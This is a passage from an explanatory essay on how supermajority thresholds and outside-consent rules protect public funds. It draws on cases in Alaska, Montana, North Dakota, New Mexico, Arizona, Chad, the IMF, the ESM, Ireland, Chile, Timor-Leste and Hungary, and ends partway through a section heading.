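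The electricity fund fared better because a lower court found it was not part of the general fund. The legislature then used an ordinary statute to move the scholarship fund out of the general fund too. Scholarships therefore no longer needed a three-quarters vote to escape future sweeps, and a blocking minority had one fewer programme to threaten. The House again failed to reverse the sweep in 2022, according to Peninsula Clarion's *House passes operating mental health budgets fails to pass effective date*.

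### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, a proposal to draw on the reserve received only 22 of the 30 votes it needed in the House, The Alaska Current (2025) reports. The state used other accounts instead. KTOO's *Alaska Senate deal sends high-stakes budget bill to House for final vote* (2026) attributes a withdrawal of nearly $130 million from the scholarship fund to the failed vote. The legislature had protected the scholarship fund from the sweep but had not required a supermajority to spend from it.

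By early 2026 the state needed more money for the current year, partly to repay the scholarship fund. The Senate majority was one vote short of three-quarters and the House majority nine short. *Alaska Senate approves fast-track budget bill to cover disasters, transportation projects* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the Senate's six minority Republicans used their leverage to cut a $531 million bill to $373.5 million. They removed money for prisons and Medicaid, among other items, but their leader, Mike Cronk, said these could return later.

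Some returned within two weeks. The final bill came to $449.6 million, including money for prison overtime and Medicaid, according to KTOO's *Alaska Legislature passes stopgap budget, amid uncertainty around war-driven oil revenues* (2026). All 40 representatives voted for the bill, but the vote to pay for it from savings fell short of the required supermajority, with 22 in favor and 18 against. It was the House's fourth vote of the year on drawing from savings. Because the minority refused the draw, the state relied on oil revenue that it had not yet received.

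War with Iran had raised the price of oil, and the state needed it to average about $74 a barrel until the end of June. House Speaker Bryce Edgmon worried that the state would have no savings to fall back on if the price dropped. The state's forecasters were 80 per cent confident that the next fiscal year's average would be between $45 and $130, according to KTOO's *Supplemental budget bill stalls as Alaska House mulls war-fueled oil price forecast* (2026). Prices stayed high, and by September the state expected to add about $341 million to the reserve, according to KYUK's *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (2026).

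The same price rise weakened the minority, because the next year's budget no longer needed money from savings. An earlier House draft had offered a dividend of about $3,800 if three-quarters of each house agreed to spend nearly half the reserve, and $1,500 otherwise. KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reports that Senate leaders opposed the larger payment. It might well have failed under a simple majority too. The House passed the final budget by 21 to 19, with a $1,000 dividend and a $200 energy payment, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*.

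### Did the threshold save money?

Alaska has had two other large accounts that a simple majority could spend from: the Permanent Fund's earnings reserve and an ordinary savings account called the Statutory Budget Reserve. The Legislative Finance Division's *LFD Budget History Graphs* (2024) gives the balances of all three.

| End of fiscal year | Constitutional Budget Reserve (usually three-quarters) | Statutory Budget Reserve (simple majority) | Realised earnings reserve (simple majority) |
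|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $10.6 billion | $5.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 2014 | $12.8 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 2015 | $10.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 2016 | $6.4 billion | $0.3 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 2018 | $2.6 billion | $0.2 billion | $16.5 billion |
| 2021 | $1.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2023 | $2.4 billion | $0.0 billion | $8.8 billion |

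The Statutory Budget Reserve was nearly empty by 2015, while the constitutional reserve still held $10.2 billion. That fits the claim that the higher threshold protected savings, at least for a few years. Over the next three years, however, the constitutional reserve fell by three-quarters while the earnings reserve more than doubled. Fear of the voters protected the earnings better than the three-quarters vote rule protected the constitutional reserve, but only until fiscal year 2019, when the state began drawing on the earnings each year for the budget.

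Some of the withdrawals were probably sensible. In 2014 the legislature took $3 billion, with broad support, to pay down what the state owed its retirement systems. The reserve had by then recovered from a low of about $2.1 billion in 2003, because higher oil taxes and prices let legislators put billions back. The repayment rule, which directs leftover money into the reserve, may have helped that recovery more than the threshold did.

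The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Constitutional Budget Reserve* puts the more recent low at $0.9 billion in June 2022, although the legislature's figure for that date is $2.5 billion. The department reports a balance of $2.9 billion in June 2025 and $2.99 billion at the end of January 2026. The refused draws helped keep that money in the reserve, but the balance overstates the saving because the state spent money from other accounts instead.

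The claim that the threshold raises spending fits what happened in 2015, when the deal that won the minority's votes added $30 million to the April plan. In 2019 the House minority wanted larger dividends, which would also have cost more. But in March 2026 the Senate minority demanded a smaller bill. The threshold's effect on spending therefore depends on what the blocking minority wants and how much it would suffer if the vote failed. House Republicans could refuse in 2026 with little harm to themselves because they expected oil revenue to cover the spending.

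### Montana and North Dakota

Montana's constitution puts at least half of the state's tax on coal production into a trust. The legislature can spend the principal only if three-quarters of the members of each house vote for it, which means 75 of 100 representatives and 38 of 50 senators. A simple majority can spend the income. Unlike Alaska, Montana does not let a simple majority spend the principal when revenue falls.

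The Montana threshold is as high as Alaska's, but a failed vote does much less damage. The trust keeps its principal, and its income continues to support the budget. A blocking minority can stop a new project but cannot close existing services, so the majority has less reason to offer it concessions in exchange for votes. The trust has grown to more than $1 billion, but this growth is weak evidence about the threshold's effect because Montana, unlike Alaska, never relied on the principal to cover large yearly deficits.

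North Dakota sets a lower threshold but also limits how much can be spent. Its Legacy Fund receives 30 per cent of the state's oil and gas tax revenue. Spending any principal requires the votes of two-thirds of the members of each house, or 63 of 94 representatives and 32 of 47 senators. Even then, the legislature may spend at most 5 per cent of the principal in each two-year budget period, a limit that voters lowered from 15 per cent in 2024. The legislature has used the fund's earnings but appears not to have spent any principal.

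The limit applies even when every legislator wants to spend more. Alaska's reserve fell from $10.1 billion in June 2015 to $3.9 billion in June 2017, according to the state's revenue department. Under a 5 per cent limit, the legislature could have withdrawn only about $0.5 billion over those two years, and would have had to cover the other $5.7 billion or so with taxes, spending cuts or other savings. A limit that tight suits a fund for later generations better than a reserve for bad years.

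### What studies of tax thresholds can add

Many American states require a supermajority to raise taxes, and economists have studied those rules more closely than thresholds for spending from funds. The effect of the tax rules is hard to measure because voters who dislike taxes are more likely to adopt one, and would probably have low taxes without it. In a simple comparison between states, the effect of voters' attitudes would look like an effect of the rule.

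The economist Brian Knight addressed this problem in *Supermajority Voting Requirements for Tax Increases* (2000). He followed states over time and allowed for lasting differences between them. He also used differences in how easily states can amend their constitutions, assuming that these affect taxes only through whether a state adopts a supermajority rule. He concluded that supermajority requirements had reduced taxes. That conclusion depends on his assumption, which might fail if states that make amendments easy also differ in how voters control taxes by other means.

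Lower taxes do not mean that savings are better protected. Alaskan legislators long used the budget reserve to avoid new taxes, so a rule that made taxes harder to raise could have led them to drain it faster. Knight's results also concern rules for raising taxes, whereas a fund's threshold governs spending money the state already has. Tax rates also don't show whether a blocked withdrawal would have raided the fund or paid for an urgent repair.

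## Consent from another government or an international body

Some governments can change a fund only if a body outside their own political system agrees. The US Congress must approve changes to school funds in New Mexico and Arizona, and the World Bank once had similar power over Chad's oil revenue. Such a body is hard for a local faction to capture. But it may have little stake in the fund, unlike the Canadian provinces, whose own workers pay into the Canada Pension Plan. It may also have no way to stop a government that makes changes without its consent.

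### New Mexico: a few lines in a spending bill

The Enabling Act of 1910, which set the terms for New Mexico and Arizona to become states, granted them large areas of federal land to hold in trust, mostly for public schools. It also made them bar any later change to the terms of the grant without Congress's consent. In *Pierce v. Ducey* (2018), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, the judge explains why the terms were so strict. Legislatures in older states had squandered their land and the money from it, and the Territory of New Mexico had unlawfully disposed of timber on land it received in 1898. Senator Albert Beveridge, whose committee rewrote the bill, also warned that Congress could repeal any other law but not a statehood act.

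New Mexico's Land Grant Permanent Fund pays its 21 beneficiaries 5 per cent of its average value over five years. In 2022 the state asked voters to approve paying out an extra 1.25 per cent a year from the public schools' share of the fund. The New Mexico Legislative Council Service's *Summary of and Arguments For & Against the Constitutional Amendments* (2022) estimates the extra payment at about $211 million for fiscal year 2023. Public schools would get 40 per cent of it, and the other 60 per cent would pay for the education of children too young for kindergarten.

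Only the second part, the share for early childhood education, needed Congress's consent. The Enabling Act reserves the school fund for public schools, so early childhood education was a new use, and under the amendment this share would have no effect without that consent. The public schools' share took effect as soon as voters approved it, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *Opinion 2024-03* (2024). A refusal would have blocked about $127 million a year but not the other $85 million.

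The state legislature passed the amendment in March 2021 (Associated Press, 2021). Senator Martin Heinrich and Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced a consent bill in Congress that December. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2022 (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, *N.M. Congressional Democrats Secure Language To Unlock Major Investments In Early Childhood*), and voters approved the amendment on 8 November. Consent was still in doubt in mid-December, when Congress was perhaps a week from leaving Washington (McKay, 2022). Democrats from New Mexico blamed House Republicans for the delay and appealed to Yvette Herrell, the state's departing Republican representative, for help. If that Congress had ended without passing the bill, its sponsors would have had to introduce it again in the next one.

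Congress consented in a few lines of a 4,126-page spending bill, as The Journal's *Congress greenlights N.M. plan to tap land grant fund for education* reported. The bill became law on 29 December 2022, 51 days after New Mexico's vote and just over a year after Heinrich and Stansbury introduced their own bill.

Even the state's lawyers seem to have missed those lines. In February 2024 the New Mexico Department of Justice advised a military institute that Congress had not approved the early childhood share. It cited only the separate consent bill, which had stalled in the Senate. Consent this easy to overlook is weak evidence that many members of Congress considered whether the fund could afford the payment.

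Under New Mexico's own safeguards, the extra payment stops automatically if the fund's five-year average value falls below $17 billion. The legislature can also suspend it, but only by a three-fifths vote of each house. That takes 42 of the 70 representatives, while proposing the amendment took 36, so it is harder for legislators to stop the extra withdrawals than it was to put them before the voters.

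### Arizona pays first and gets consent later

Arizona's school trust could originally spend only its interest, and inflation wore down the capital. In 1998 voters approved a new formula that paid out the fund's average return above inflation. If the fund averaged $2 billion over five years and returned 8 per cent a year, with inflation at 2 per cent, the payout would be 6 per cent, or $120 million. The change also needed the consent of Congress, which approved this sensible correction fairly quickly, the following year.

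Arizona made its next two changes without waiting for Congress. In 2012 voters replaced the formula with a flat 2.5 per cent for eight years. In May 2016, to settle a lawsuit over years of underfunded schools, they passed Proposition 123, which raised the rate to 6.9 per cent for a decade. It won 50.9 per cent of the vote, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Michael Pierce v. Douglas A. Ducey*, and the state started paying at once. If the fund earned 5 per cent a year above inflation and received no new money from land, ten years of payments at 6.9 per cent would reduce its purchasing power by about a sixth. The legislature could temporarily cut the rate to protect the capital but was not required to.

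Michael Pierce, an Arizona citizen, sued the day after the election. The dispute was over a cross-reference in the Enabling Act. When Congress consented to the 1998 formula, it wrote into the Act that distributions should be made "as provided in Article 10, Section 7" of the state constitution. Governor Doug Ducey thought this included any later amendments to the section, so the state could now set the rate without Congress's consent, while Pierce thought it meant only the version Congress had read in 1999. New Mexico's Enabling Act has a similar cross-reference, which may be why the state saw no need to ask Congress about the higher rate itself.

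On 23 March 2018, while the case was pending, Congress consented to Proposition 123 in another large spending bill. The state had been paying the higher rate for 22 months. Three days later, Judge Neil Wake ruled that Arizona had acted illegally before the consent and had spent principal that belonged to later generations of schoolchildren. He found that Congress had approved one formula in 1999 without giving up control over later changes. Tucson Weekly reports that he ruled for Pierce again in September 2019, declaring that future changes would also need consent.

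The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit set that judgment aside in *Michael Pierce v. Douglas Ducey* (2020). Pierce had conceded that he suffered no personal loss, so he had no right to sue in federal court. Congress had also ended the dispute by consenting, and an argument about a future amendment was premature. The court did not decide what the 1999 wording meant. Pierce then won in state court, but an appeals court dismissed that case too in October 2022 because Congress's consent had made it moot, according to Midpage's *Pierce v. Ducey* (2022).

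Six years of litigation did not settle whether Arizona needs Congress's consent to change the rate, and another suit may not settle it either. A plaintiff would have to sue after an amendment passes but before Congress consents, and in federal court would also have to show a personal loss. That is difficult because the schools gain from higher payments and the pupils who might lose are not yet born. The Enabling Act requires the US Attorney General to enforce it, and the Ninth Circuit read it as leaving federal suits to that official. No Attorney General appears to have brought one over Proposition 123.

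The higher payments stopped anyway when Proposition 123 expired on 30 June 2025 and the rate fell back to 2.5 per cent, according to ABC15's *Billions of dollars in education funding at stake in Arizona budget showdown*. The legislature has covered the gap of roughly $300 million a year from the state's general budget. Governor Katie Hobbs suggested a rate of 10.9 per cent, which the Republican senator J.D. Mesnard called robbing future generations. She later pressed for extending the old terms unchanged.

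In 2026 Arizona legislators failed for the third year running to agree on a replacement for Proposition 123. Arizona Capitol Times' *Another year, still no deal on Prop. 123* (2026) reports that Republicans wanted the money to go to teachers' pay, and some also wanted constitutional protection for school choice programmes. Democrats wanted schools to choose how to spend the money. FOX 10 Phoenix's *2026 Election* (2026) describes eight measures on the November ballot, none of which would renew Proposition 123. The proposition's expiry date and the disagreement within Arizona have therefore protected the fund's capital where the need for outside consent did not.

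### Chad repays its way out

Chad is landlocked, so in the 1990s a group of companies led by Exxon planned to export its oil by pipeline through Cameroon. The companies wanted the World Bank involved, partly because that would make the two governments less likely to break their promises. The Bank wanted an assurance that the revenue would reach the poor. Chad's parliament therefore passed a law, promulgated in January 1999, that divided up the royalties and dividends in advance. Out of every $100 million, $10 million would go to a fund for future generations, $72 million to priority sectors such as health, education and rural development, $4.5 million to the oil region, and $13.5 million to the general budget.

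The law was an ordinary statute, but in the agreement for a World Bank loan of about $40 million, approved in June 2000, Chad promised not to weaken it without the Bank's consent. The companies paid the royalties into an account in London, which also gave the Bank some control over the money. But the arrangement did not cover company income tax or oil from fields developed later, and both became important as production grew.

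In late December 2005, about two years after exports began, Chad's parliament amended the law without the Bank's agreement. The amendment abolished the future generations fund, which held about $36 million, doubled the share for the general budget, and added security to the priority sectors. President Idriss Déby's government argued that it faced rebels on the border with Sudan and could not pay its civil servants. Rebels did attack the capital the following April, but allowing the government to count weapons as priority spending still defeated most of the law's purpose.

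Chad had changed the rule in a few weeks, and the Bank reacted within days. In January 2006 it suspended new lending and $124 million of payments on existing projects, and the London account was frozen. Chad threatened to shut down oil production. The two sides reached an interim compromise in April and a fuller one in July, in which Chad promised to spend 70 per cent of its 2007 budget on reducing poverty. The future generations fund was not restored.

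Even that compromise lasted only as long as the loan. By 2008 Chad was earning more than $1 billion a year from oil, and in September it repaid what it owed on the project, about $66 million. The Bank withdrew and lost its say over the revenue. Its sanctions had worked to some extent in 2006, when Chad badly needed cash. But a borrower is most likely to need restraint when revenue is high, and by then it can afford to repay. The Bank could have asked for a much longer loan or a penalty for early repayment.

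### The IMF's 85 per cent

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries in financial trouble, mostly from money that its members subscribe. Each member's subscription, called a quota, largely determines its share of the votes. Amending the IMF's founding agreement requires acceptance by three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so the other members cannot reach 85 per cent without it. A change in quotas also needs 85 per cent of the votes, and no member's quota can change without that member's consent.

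In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a package that doubled the quotas. It moved about 6 percentage points of quota share to fast-growing economies, and China's share rose from about 4 per cent to 6.4 per cent. The package also required elections for every seat on the executive board, some of which the largest members had filled by appointment. The election requirement needed an amendment, and the new quotas could not take effect without that amendment.

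The governors aimed to finish by October 2012. By 2015, 147 countries had accepted the amendment, far more than three-fifths of the membership, but they held only about 77 per cent of the votes. The US government had supported the package from the start, but under American law it could not accept the amendment without authority from Congress. Congress gave that authority on 18 December 2015, again in a large spending bill. The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, five years after the governors' vote.

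In exchange for its consent, Congress asked for an end to an exemption that had let the IMF make very large loans to countries whose debts looked doubtful, as it had to Greece in 2010. The IMF's board abolished the exemption in January 2016. A single national legislature had used its veto over one reform to secure another.

While the reform waited, the IMF kept lending because members had agreed to lend it several hundred billion dollars on top of their quotas. The borrowing met the urgent need for money but left the distribution of votes unchanged, so the delay did little harm to those who benefited from the old distribution of power. The same problem may recur with the further 50 per cent increase in quotas that the governors approved in December 2023, as too few members had consented by the first deadline in November 2024.

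### The European Stability Mechanism

Euro-area governments set up the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) in 2012 to lend to members that could not borrow at affordable interest rates. The finance ministers who govern it must normally approve a loan unanimously, but a minister who is absent or abstains does not block approval. A government that dislikes a loan but fears the consequences of refusing it can therefore let it pass.

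The treaty has a faster procedure for emergencies. The European Commission and the European Central Bank must both conclude that failing to act urgently would threaten the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area. The ministers can then approve the loan with 85 per cent of the votes cast. They must also move money into a separate reserve to cover losses on the loan, which gives outvoted members some protection.

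Each country's votes are proportional to its share of the capital. Finland, the Netherlands and Austria together hold about 10 per cent. Any one of them can veto an ordinary loan, but all three together cannot block an emergency one. Germany holds about 27 per cent, France 20 and Italy 18, so each can veto either kind of loan.

The ministers cannot lower the threshold just by declaring an emergency, because two institutions without a vote must agree first. That safeguard would matter at least as much for a fund whose AI manager was losing money every day. It is hard to judge how well the safeguard works because the ministers appear never to have used the emergency procedure. The procedure may still have weakened small members' threats to block decisions in ordinary negotiations.

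The emergency procedure covers loans but not changes to the treaty, which every member must ratify. In January and February 2021 the members signed a revision that would let the ESM lend up to €68 billion to the Single Resolution Fund, a bank-financed pool for dealing with failing banks. They had hoped to have this lending arrangement in place by early 2022. Every member except Italy ratified the revision. On 21 December 2023 the lower house of Italy's parliament rejected it by 184 votes to 72, with 44 abstentions.

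Parties in Italy's governing coalition had long argued that the revision could make it easier to force losses on holders of Italian government bonds. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had also treated ratification as part of a wider bargain over European budget rules. Finance ministers had reached a deal on those rules the day before the vote. At the end of 2025, almost five years after the signing, Italy had still not ratified the revision and the original treaty remained in force. Italy's share is large enough that it could also have blocked the revision under an 85 per cent rule for amendments.

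### Why some of these vetoes held

The vetoes at the IMF and the ESM held because a change has no legal effect until the last necessary member agrees, so the United States and Italy could block one by doing nothing. In Arizona and Chad, the government could change its own law and start spending, and someone else then had to stop it. Pierce could not stop Arizona in court, and the World Bank could stop Chad only while Chad needed its money. New Mexico falls in between. Its amendment withheld the early childhood money until Congress agreed, but the state had written that condition itself, and Arizona's experience suggests that New Mexico might have been able to pay out the money without waiting.

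A fund's founders can make outside consent harder to ignore by placing the money with a custodian who must follow the existing rule until the outside party agrees in writing to change it. They should also give someone with a reason to object the right to sue before the money is spent. Chad's London account came close to this arrangement, but Chad could end the World Bank's power to freeze the account by repaying a loan.

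Requiring outside consent does not ensure that the outsider examines the proposal carefully or answers quickly. Congress consented to New Mexico's and Arizona's changes and to the IMF reform in spending bills that its members had strong reasons to pass, whatever they thought of those few lines. The 51-day wait did little harm to New Mexico's children, but the IMF reform took five years, and a fund losing 2 per cent of its remaining capital a month would lose about 70 per cent of its capital in that time.

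The ESM's emergency vote is the only one of these rules that shortens the wait when delay is dangerous. The other rules set no date by which the outsider must answer. A deadline would help, provided that the founders also decided whether silence counts as consent or refusal. If it counted as consent, a government could propose a change that lets it raid the fund while the outside legislature was distracted, then wait for the deadline to pass. If it counted as refusal, the outsider could block a needed change without defending the decision.

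## How these rules are evaded or turned to the captor's use

Chad escaped the World Bank's veto by repaying a loan. A government whose fund has only domestic protections can often evade them legally. Ireland amended a protection that existed only in statute. In Chile, a large supermajority voted to release pension savings early. Timor-Leste had its fund lend money that would have been hard to withdraw. Hungary's governing party already held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, so it could put public assets under protections that only another two-thirds majority could remove.

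### Ireland: a ban that a simple majority could lift

Ireland set up the National Pensions Reserve Fund to help pay for pensions between 2025 and 2055. The Irish Statute Book's *National Pensions Reserve Fund Act, 2000* (2000) required the government to pay in 1 per cent of gross national product every year and barred the fund from paying anything to the Exchequer, the state's central account, before 2025. A separate commission invested the money for the best financial return but could not buy Irish government bonds or control a company. The Act set no special threshold for changing its rules on deposits, withdrawals or the investment mandate.

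By early 2009 a property crash had brought the Irish banks close to collapse, and the government wanted to put €7 billion into the two largest, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland. The lower house, the Dáil, debated the final stages of the bill on 4 March and passed it by 74 votes to 62, according to the parliamentary record (Oireachtas, *Investment of the National Pensions Reserve Fund and Miscellaneous Provisions Bill 2009*, 2009). The upper house approved it by 24 to 13 the next day, and it became law at once.

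The Irish Statute Book's *Investment of the National Pensions Reserve Fund and Miscellaneous Provisions Act 2009* let the finance minister order the commission to buy shares in a listed bank. He first had to conclude that the purchase was needed to repair a severe economic disruption or to protect the financial system from one. He had to consult the governor of the central bank and the financial regulator but did not need their agreement. The ban on payments to the Exchequer stayed in force, because buying bank shares counted as an investment.

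Olivia Mitchell, an opposition member, accused the government of raiding the fund. In the debate recorded by the Oireachtas (2009), the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, replied that the fund would own the investments and earn 8 per cent a year on them. No more than €4 billion would come from money already in the fund, and the rest would come from contributions the government paid early. This was a good case for emergency use, because a banking collapse would have reduced employment and tax revenue, which also pay for pensions. Even Labour's Joan Burton agreed that the two banks needed rescuing.

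But the emergency power had no expiry date or upper limit. The Dáil rejected an amendment by Arthur Morgan that would have required both houses to consent to any investment above €7 billion. Lenihan argued that advance notice of large share sales could move the markets. He said he would inform the Dáil beforehand if confidentiality allowed, but would not guarantee it.

In December 2010, after Ireland had agreed to borrow from the European Union and the IMF, the government changed the fund again. The Dáil passed all stages of the bill in one day, by 78 votes to 71, despite opposition complaints about the rush, according to RTÉ's *Dáil approves restructuring of banking sector*. The Irish Statute Book's *Credit Institutions (Stabilisation) Act 2010* (2010) ended a ten-year-old ban on withdrawals before 2025 by letting the minister order payments to the Exchequer in 2011, 2012 and 2013 for capital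 spending. It also let him skip the contributions for 2012 and 2013 and make the fund buy government debt.

The fund eventually put about €20.7 billion into the two banks, more than its value at the end of 2008. The state later made an overall profit on Bank of Ireland and recovered most of what it had put into Allied Irish Banks. But future pensioners lost the fund. A 2014 law turned what remained into the Ireland Strategic Investment Fund, which invests commercially to support the Irish economy. In 2024 Ireland had to start another fund for the costs of an ageing population.

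Under a two-thirds rule, the 2009 bill would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast, 17 more than it got. The opposition might have supplied those votes in return for Morgan's limit and a cap on bankers' pay, both of which it wanted. The fund would then have rescued the banks and been better protected against later withdrawals. But bargaining takes time, as Alaska's legislature found in 2015, and it is hard to know how long the Irish banks could have waited.

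### Chile: a withdrawal with overwhelming support

Private companies manage Chilean workers' individual retirement accounts. Each account belongs to the worker, so an early withdrawal mostly reduces that worker's own pension, whereas a withdrawal from a common fund can take money from people not yet born. The Chilean votes are still good evidence of how a supermajority rule works when most voters want money immediately.

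In July 2020, during the pandemic, members of Chile's Congress used the stricter procedure for amending the constitution to get around another protection, the president's control over which pension bills Congress could consider. Only the president can propose ordinary laws on social security, and President Sebastián Piñera opposed early withdrawals from pension savings. Members of Congress could propose constitutional amendments without him, so they added a temporary article to the constitution that allowed a withdrawal. This needed the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, or 93 of 155 deputies and 26 of 43 senators.

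The Chamber of Deputies gave the amendment final approval on 23 July by 116 votes to 28, with 5 abstentions. Members of Piñera's coalition voted in favour, and he signed it the next day. The 116 votes would also have met a two-thirds requirement of 104 deputies, but would have fallen one short of three-quarters.

The amendment let people withdraw 10 per cent of their savings or about 1 million pesos (roughly $1,300), whichever was more. People with small accounts could therefore withdraw a much larger share of their savings. Someone with 3 million pesos could take a third, and two more withdrawals on the same terms would leave only new contributions and returns.

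Piñera headed off a second withdrawal amendment by sponsoring a similar law, which Congress passed in December 2020. In April 2021 Congress approved a third withdrawal by amendment, and Chile's Constitutional Court declined to hear Piñera's challenge. The three withdrawals totaled about $50 billion, roughly a quarter of the system's savings.

Many households badly needed the money, because lockdowns had stopped them working and government aid was slow to arrive. The threshold failed to stop the withdrawals because the parties' votes were not independent. All the parties faced voters who would receive cash within weeks and bear the cost decades later. The threshold blocked a fourth withdrawal when opinion was more divided and inflation was rising. That proposal fell short of three-fifths in the Senate in November 2021.

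Chileans wanted the money although they knew that most of it was coming out of their own pensions. Voters might be even less careful with a common fund.

### Timor-Leste: lending what it could not easily withdraw

Timor-Leste's Petroleum Fund holds the country's oil and gas revenue and was worth about $17 billion in 2019. Its law sets a sustainable yearly withdrawal, which was about $530 million that year. To withdraw more, the government must explain to parliament why doing so is in the country's long-term interest.

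In late 2018 the government agreed to pay ConocoPhillips and Shell $650 million for a majority share of Greater Sunrise, an undeveloped offshore gas field. The president vetoed a budget that would have withdrawn the money from the fund, and the government took the purchase out of it. The fund then lent the $650 million to the national oil company at 4.5 per cent interest. Parliament had amended the petroleum law, over another presidential veto, to allow this kind of financing.

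The loan counted as an investment, so it used up none of the sustainable withdrawal, just as Varland's loan to its railway did not count as spending the principal. Supporters of the purchase hoped that control of the field would let the country process the gas on its own coast. That may have been a reasonable goal for a poor country whose older fields were running out. But repayment depended on a field that was producing nothing, and a commercial lender would probably have charged more than 4.5 per cent.

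A government can also evade these rules by skipping deposits to the fund, as Ireland's 2010 law allowed, or by filling the board with people who interpret the mandate as it wishes. If the law protects the fund's capital but not its income, as in Alaska, the definition of income determines how much the legislature can spend.

A government can also borrow against the fund. Suppose Varland's government borrows 40 billion crowns at 4 per cent. It can spend the 40 billion immediately and pay the interest, 1.6 billion a year, out of the fund's annual return of 5 billion. The fund still holds its protected 100 billion, but the province is 40 billion poorer. Norway prevents this by generally banning borrowing for the budget while its fund has capital.

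Founders can close each gap with another protected rule, but such a rule can also block sound decisions. For example, a ban on all loans to state companies would have stopped the Greater Sunrise purchase, but it would also stop a sound loan.

### Hungary: public assets behind a two-thirds law

Hungary's constitution reserves many subjects for "cardinal" laws, which need the votes of two-thirds of the members of parliament present. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, adopted that constitution in 2011 with its own two-thirds majority. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, warned that placing more policies under such laws would leave less for later elections to decide.

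In 2021 Fidesz used a two-thirds vote to set up a class of foundations to run universities and other public services. The foundations received more than 1,000 billion forints in public assets, including 1,750 properties and shares in the oil company MOL and the drug maker Richter, according to mfor.hu's *A tiszás kétharmad ezermilliárdos vagyont szerezhet vissza egyetlen gombnyomással*. By the end of 2024 their balance sheets totaled 3,058.7 billion forints, or about $9.9 billion at the June 2026 exchange rate.

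The law was hard to repeal, and the foundations' boards were just as hard to remove. 444's *A kormány belenyúl a NER párhuzamos valóságába* (2026) explains that members held their seats for life and chose new members themselves, and that outsiders had no effective legal means of controlling them. Many members were politicians. Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director (no relation to him), chaired the foundation behind the Mathias Corvinus Collegium (MCC), a college that trained future Fidesz supporters. The foundation received assets worth more than 500 billion forints, including a tenth of MOL's shares.

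A government with a simple majority could not have changed any of this. But on 12 April 2026 the opposition party Tisza won two-thirds of the seats, and on 15 June parliament amended the constitution to let the state take back what it had given the foundations and the returns on it. 444's *Az állam visszakéri a pénzt a kekváktól, és Orbán sem lehet többet* (2026) reports that Tisza and the far-right party Mi Hazánk voted in favour and Fidesz against. An earlier draft would have treated all the foundations' property as national assets, but the final text excluded property that had not come from the state.

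Haász (2026), in *Benyújtotta a kormány az uniós források hazahozatalához szükséges törvényjavaslatot*, reported that a separate bill would abolish 15 foundations that did not run universities, including MCC's. The government planned to recover their state assets by 31 August and return private donors' money, according to Portfolio's *Az igazságügyi miniszter elárulta, hogyan kerülhet vissza az államhoz a KEKVÁ-kba kiszervezett* (2026). The university foundations had until 1 August 2027, to avoid disrupting teaching, but had to choose new boards sooner.

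Tisza also had a financial reason to hurry. The European Union had frozen a large part of Hungary's funding, partly because of the foundations, and Hungary would permanently lose some of that money unless it met the EU's conditions by the end of August. If Tisza had fallen one seat short of a two-thirds majority, it would have needed votes from Mi Hazánk or Fidesz, and either could have asked for a lot in return.

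Fidesz defended the foundations as protection against capture. Balázs Orbán told parliament that they guarded universities against a finance minister who wanted to take their money in an economic crisis. This is the usual argument for entrenching a public fund, and a university might well want such protection. But the argument does not explain why board members needed seats for life or the power to choose their successors.

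The reversal has its own risks, because Tisza now has the same power Fidesz had to write rules that a later simple majority cannot change. Vermes (2026) reports in *Itt a lista* that the state holds the founder's rights over a foundation until it abolishes it, and that by the end of June the government had decided which ministers would exercise those rights over the foundations outside higher education. The same constitutional amendment barred anyone who had been prime minister for eight years from holding the office again, which excludes Viktor Orbán.

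### Whether one legislature may bind the next

Hungary's constitution expressly allows cardinal laws. Lawyers disagree about whether a legislature without such authority can pass a statute that only a supermajority can repeal. If it can, Ireland's parliament could have protected the pension fund in 2000 just by adding a two-thirds clause to the Act.

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend such clauses in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002). The usual objection is that every legislature has the same power as the one before it, so none can limit the next. Posner and Vermeule reply that this assumes what it is meant to prove, since the power every legislature shares might include the power to entrench. They also point out that legislatures already bind their successors. A government that borrows for thirty years or sells public land leaves later governments with fewer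 choices, and few people think this is always illegitimate.

John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky argue in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) that clauses entrenching ordinary statutes are unconstitutional and undemocratic. If a simple majority could entrench statutes, a party that expected to lose the next election could keep its policies in force after voters had removed it. Debt constrains a later parliament less than an entrenched policy does, because the parliament has to repay the loan but can stop doing whatever the loan paid for.

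McGinnis and Rappaport defend supermajority rules in general but reject entrenchment by a simple majority. In *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003) they argue that a law should be hard to repeal only if it was equally hard to pass. By that standard, a two-thirds clause in the Irish Act would have been legitimate only if two-thirds had voted for the Act. The rule is attractive for a fund because it prevents 51 members of a 100-seat legislature from binding a later majority of 66.

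The Hungarian law of 2021 passes their test, because enacting and undoing it both required a two-thirds vote. But their case for supermajorities depends on wide agreement, and Fidesz and its ally had won only about 49 per cent of the party-list vote in 2018. The electoral system turned that into 133 of 199 seats, exactly enough for two-thirds. Founders who rely on a parliamentary supermajority should check what share of the vote can produce one. Requiring a second vote after an election, as some constitutions do, would have delayed Fidesz but probably not stopped it, since it won two-thirds of the seats at four elections in a row.

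Selling or giving away property can bind a successor more firmly than a voting rule. In 1795 Georgia's legislators sold about 35 million acres of public land very cheaply, after the buyers had bribed most of those who voted for the sale. Voters replaced many of them, and the new legislature cancelled the sale in 1796. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court accepted that a legislature can repeal its predecessor's laws, but held that Georgia could not take the land back from people who had since bought it in good faith. Hungary could recover its assets more easily because the foundations still held most of them. If the boards had sold the MOL shares and given the money away, there might have been little left to recover, even with a two-thirds majority.

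### Which captures a high threshold stops

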